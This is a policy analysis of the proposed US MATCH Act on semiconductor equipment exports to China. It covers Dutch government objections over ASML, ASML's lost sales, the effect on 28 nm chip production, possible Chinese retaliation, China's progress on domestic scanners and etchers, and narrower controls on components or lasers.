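The Dutch government considers US authority over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the US bill "extremely unwise", and Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in the dispute, reports both remarks in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), but Dutch actions support them. The Dutch parliament warned Congress in a letter that the plan could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma then cut short a visit to Qatar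 to lobby in Washington for two days (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*).

The sponsors can reply that allies get a chance to act first and can end US control by adopting equivalent rules. But the Dutch would still have to either adopt the restrictions Washington wants or have Washington impose them. The June amendment adds consultation with allies when officials choose the tools and fabs, but it keeps the deadline.

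The Netherlands already has much of the legal power it would need to restrict whole companies or countries, because its licence rules for immersion scanners apply whatever chips the buyer makes. The Dutch government could refuse every application without a new law, so the disagreement is mostly about which buyers should get licences and which government should decide.

Dutch consent also matters for enforcement, because Dutch officials and ASML hold much of the information about where scanners are and who services them. If the United States imposed the controls against Dutch wishes, it would still depend on them to reveal violations.

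### Lost sales, ordinary chips and retaliation

The earlier estimate put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. If a toolmaker that spent 15 percent of its sales on research lost that much each year, it would have to cut research by $1.35 billion a year to keep the same ratio. Zhang reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects fab construction in China to support demand in 2027 and beyond. The company would therefore lose sales it could otherwise expect to make.

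Demand outside China helps make up for sales lost there. ASML's system sales grew in 2025 even though China's share of them fell, and demand for AI chips has kept orders for its most advanced machines high. Toolmakers can also maintain research spending by accepting lower profits, though smaller suppliers that depend more on Chinese fabs may be less able to do so.

ASML also fears knock-on effects for the whole chip industry, according to *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions* (Boero, 2026). The formula for a scanner's resolution roughly shows which ordinary chips a ban on immersion scanners would affect. A dry scanner uses the same 193 nm light as an immersion scanner, but its numerical aperture is at most 0.93. With a k1 of 0.28, its finest half-pitch is about 58 nm, too coarse for the 45 nm wiring of a 28 nm chip. Fabs could still equip new lines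 for chips at about 65 nm and larger, but China could not expand 28 nm production without Chinese scanners, used machines or costly multi-patterning on dry scanners.

Existing 28 nm fabs could keep running as long as they had parts, and fabs in other countries could add capacity. But new fabs take years to build, so buyers might face higher prices in the meantime. A narrow licence for servicing mature fabs would reduce the damage, but officials would again have to check how those fabs use their equipment.

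China could also retaliate. When Congress moved to put the MATCH Act and two other measures into the defence bill in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The US suspended the Affiliates Rule and China paused new rare-earth restrictions after the same trade talks, which shows how this pressure could work. Supporters of the MATCH Act could answer that a president can't bargain away a statute as easily as a regulation. But China might then retaliate for longer, because the president would have less to offer.

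### Would Chinese toolmakers fill the gap?

ASML's warning that the act would speed up Chinese competition is plausible, although the company has an interest in making it. Chinese fabs that can't buy foreign tools have to buy domestic ones, which gives domestic makers money and the chance to improve their machines in real production.

The estimate that Chinese tools made up 35 percent of the equipment in China's fabs in 2025 combines all types of tool, so it is a poor guide to the ones that are hardest to replace. China is strong in etching. Its toolmakers dominated etcher sales to GTA in 2022, mostly before that October's controls, so government support and technical progress were already driving the shift to Chinese tools. Restrictions can still add to that shift, as Samsung and SK Hynix's interest in AMEC's tools suggests.

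Chinese lithography is much further behind. China's first immersion scanners are new and have no public record of high-volume production. Speed matters as much as resolution. If a Chinese scanner processed 100 wafers an hour, roughly the minimum for a commercial machine, making 100,000 advanced wafers a month would take about 250 of them, compared with 83 of ASML's. This assumes that the Chinese scanners match ASML's in overlay and reliability, which is unlikely for a new machine.

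Etchers faced few restrictions but had many Chinese substitutes, whereas lithography machines had few substitutes despite facing the strictest controls. Technical difficulty therefore seems to have affected the development of substitutes more than export controls have so far. A complete ban might have a different effect, since Chinese fabs have been able to keep buying at least some of ASML's immersion machines.

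A ban could be worthwhile even if it sped up China's development of its own scanners. Suppose Chinese companies would match ASML's immersion machines in 2034 without a ban and in 2031 with one. A ban from early 2027 would deny China new foreign scanners for about four years, but China would then become independent three years sooner. People who expect the next few years of AI to decide military advantage would probably accept that trade, while those who expect a long competition would worry more about losing the market and the leverage that comes with it.

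The act would last five years. Its general test covers only tools that China does not make in high volume at comparable quality. The April bill fixed that comparison at the date of enactment, while the later versions let officials repeat it each year. But tools on the minimum list, including immersion scanners, would stay on it even if Chinese makers caught up.

### Components and irreplaceable tools

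A government could instead restrict the parts that Chinese toolmakers need. The committee version directs officials to consider several, including optics, light sources, and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place with electric charge. It also lists radio-frequency generators, which power the plasma in etchers and some deposition tools, and the matching networks that deliver this power efficiently. Controls on these parts could directly slow China's efforts to replace foreign tools with its own, whereas a ban on finished tools gives Chinese toolmakers more customers.

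Components are easier to divert than finished tools. A generator fits in a crate, and factories that make solar panels or displays use similar equipment. If those factories could still buy generators, officials would have to check that the equipment stayed there, and the control would again depend on buyers' promises about use.A control on every buyer in China would avoid this problem but would also hit industries unrelated to advanced chips. American rules already restrict exports that help Chinese toolmakers, so much of the gain from controlling components would have to come from restricting suppliers in Japan and Europe.

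Lasers for immersion scanners are a better target. Few companies supply them, and their parts wear out, so a restriction would also affect scanners already in China. As with a service ban, production of older chips might suffer first.

The other narrow option is to stop sales of new immersion scanners but still allow sales of most other tools. ASML and Nikon are the only foreign suppliers of these scanners, and they sell few enough that governments could track each one. Mature fabs could still buy etchers and deposition tools and divert them, but without more scanners they could expand advanced production only by taking scanners from other work. American toolmakers would keep most of their Chinese sales and ASML would bear nearly all of the cost, so the Netherlands would have little reason to agree unless the United States offered something in return.
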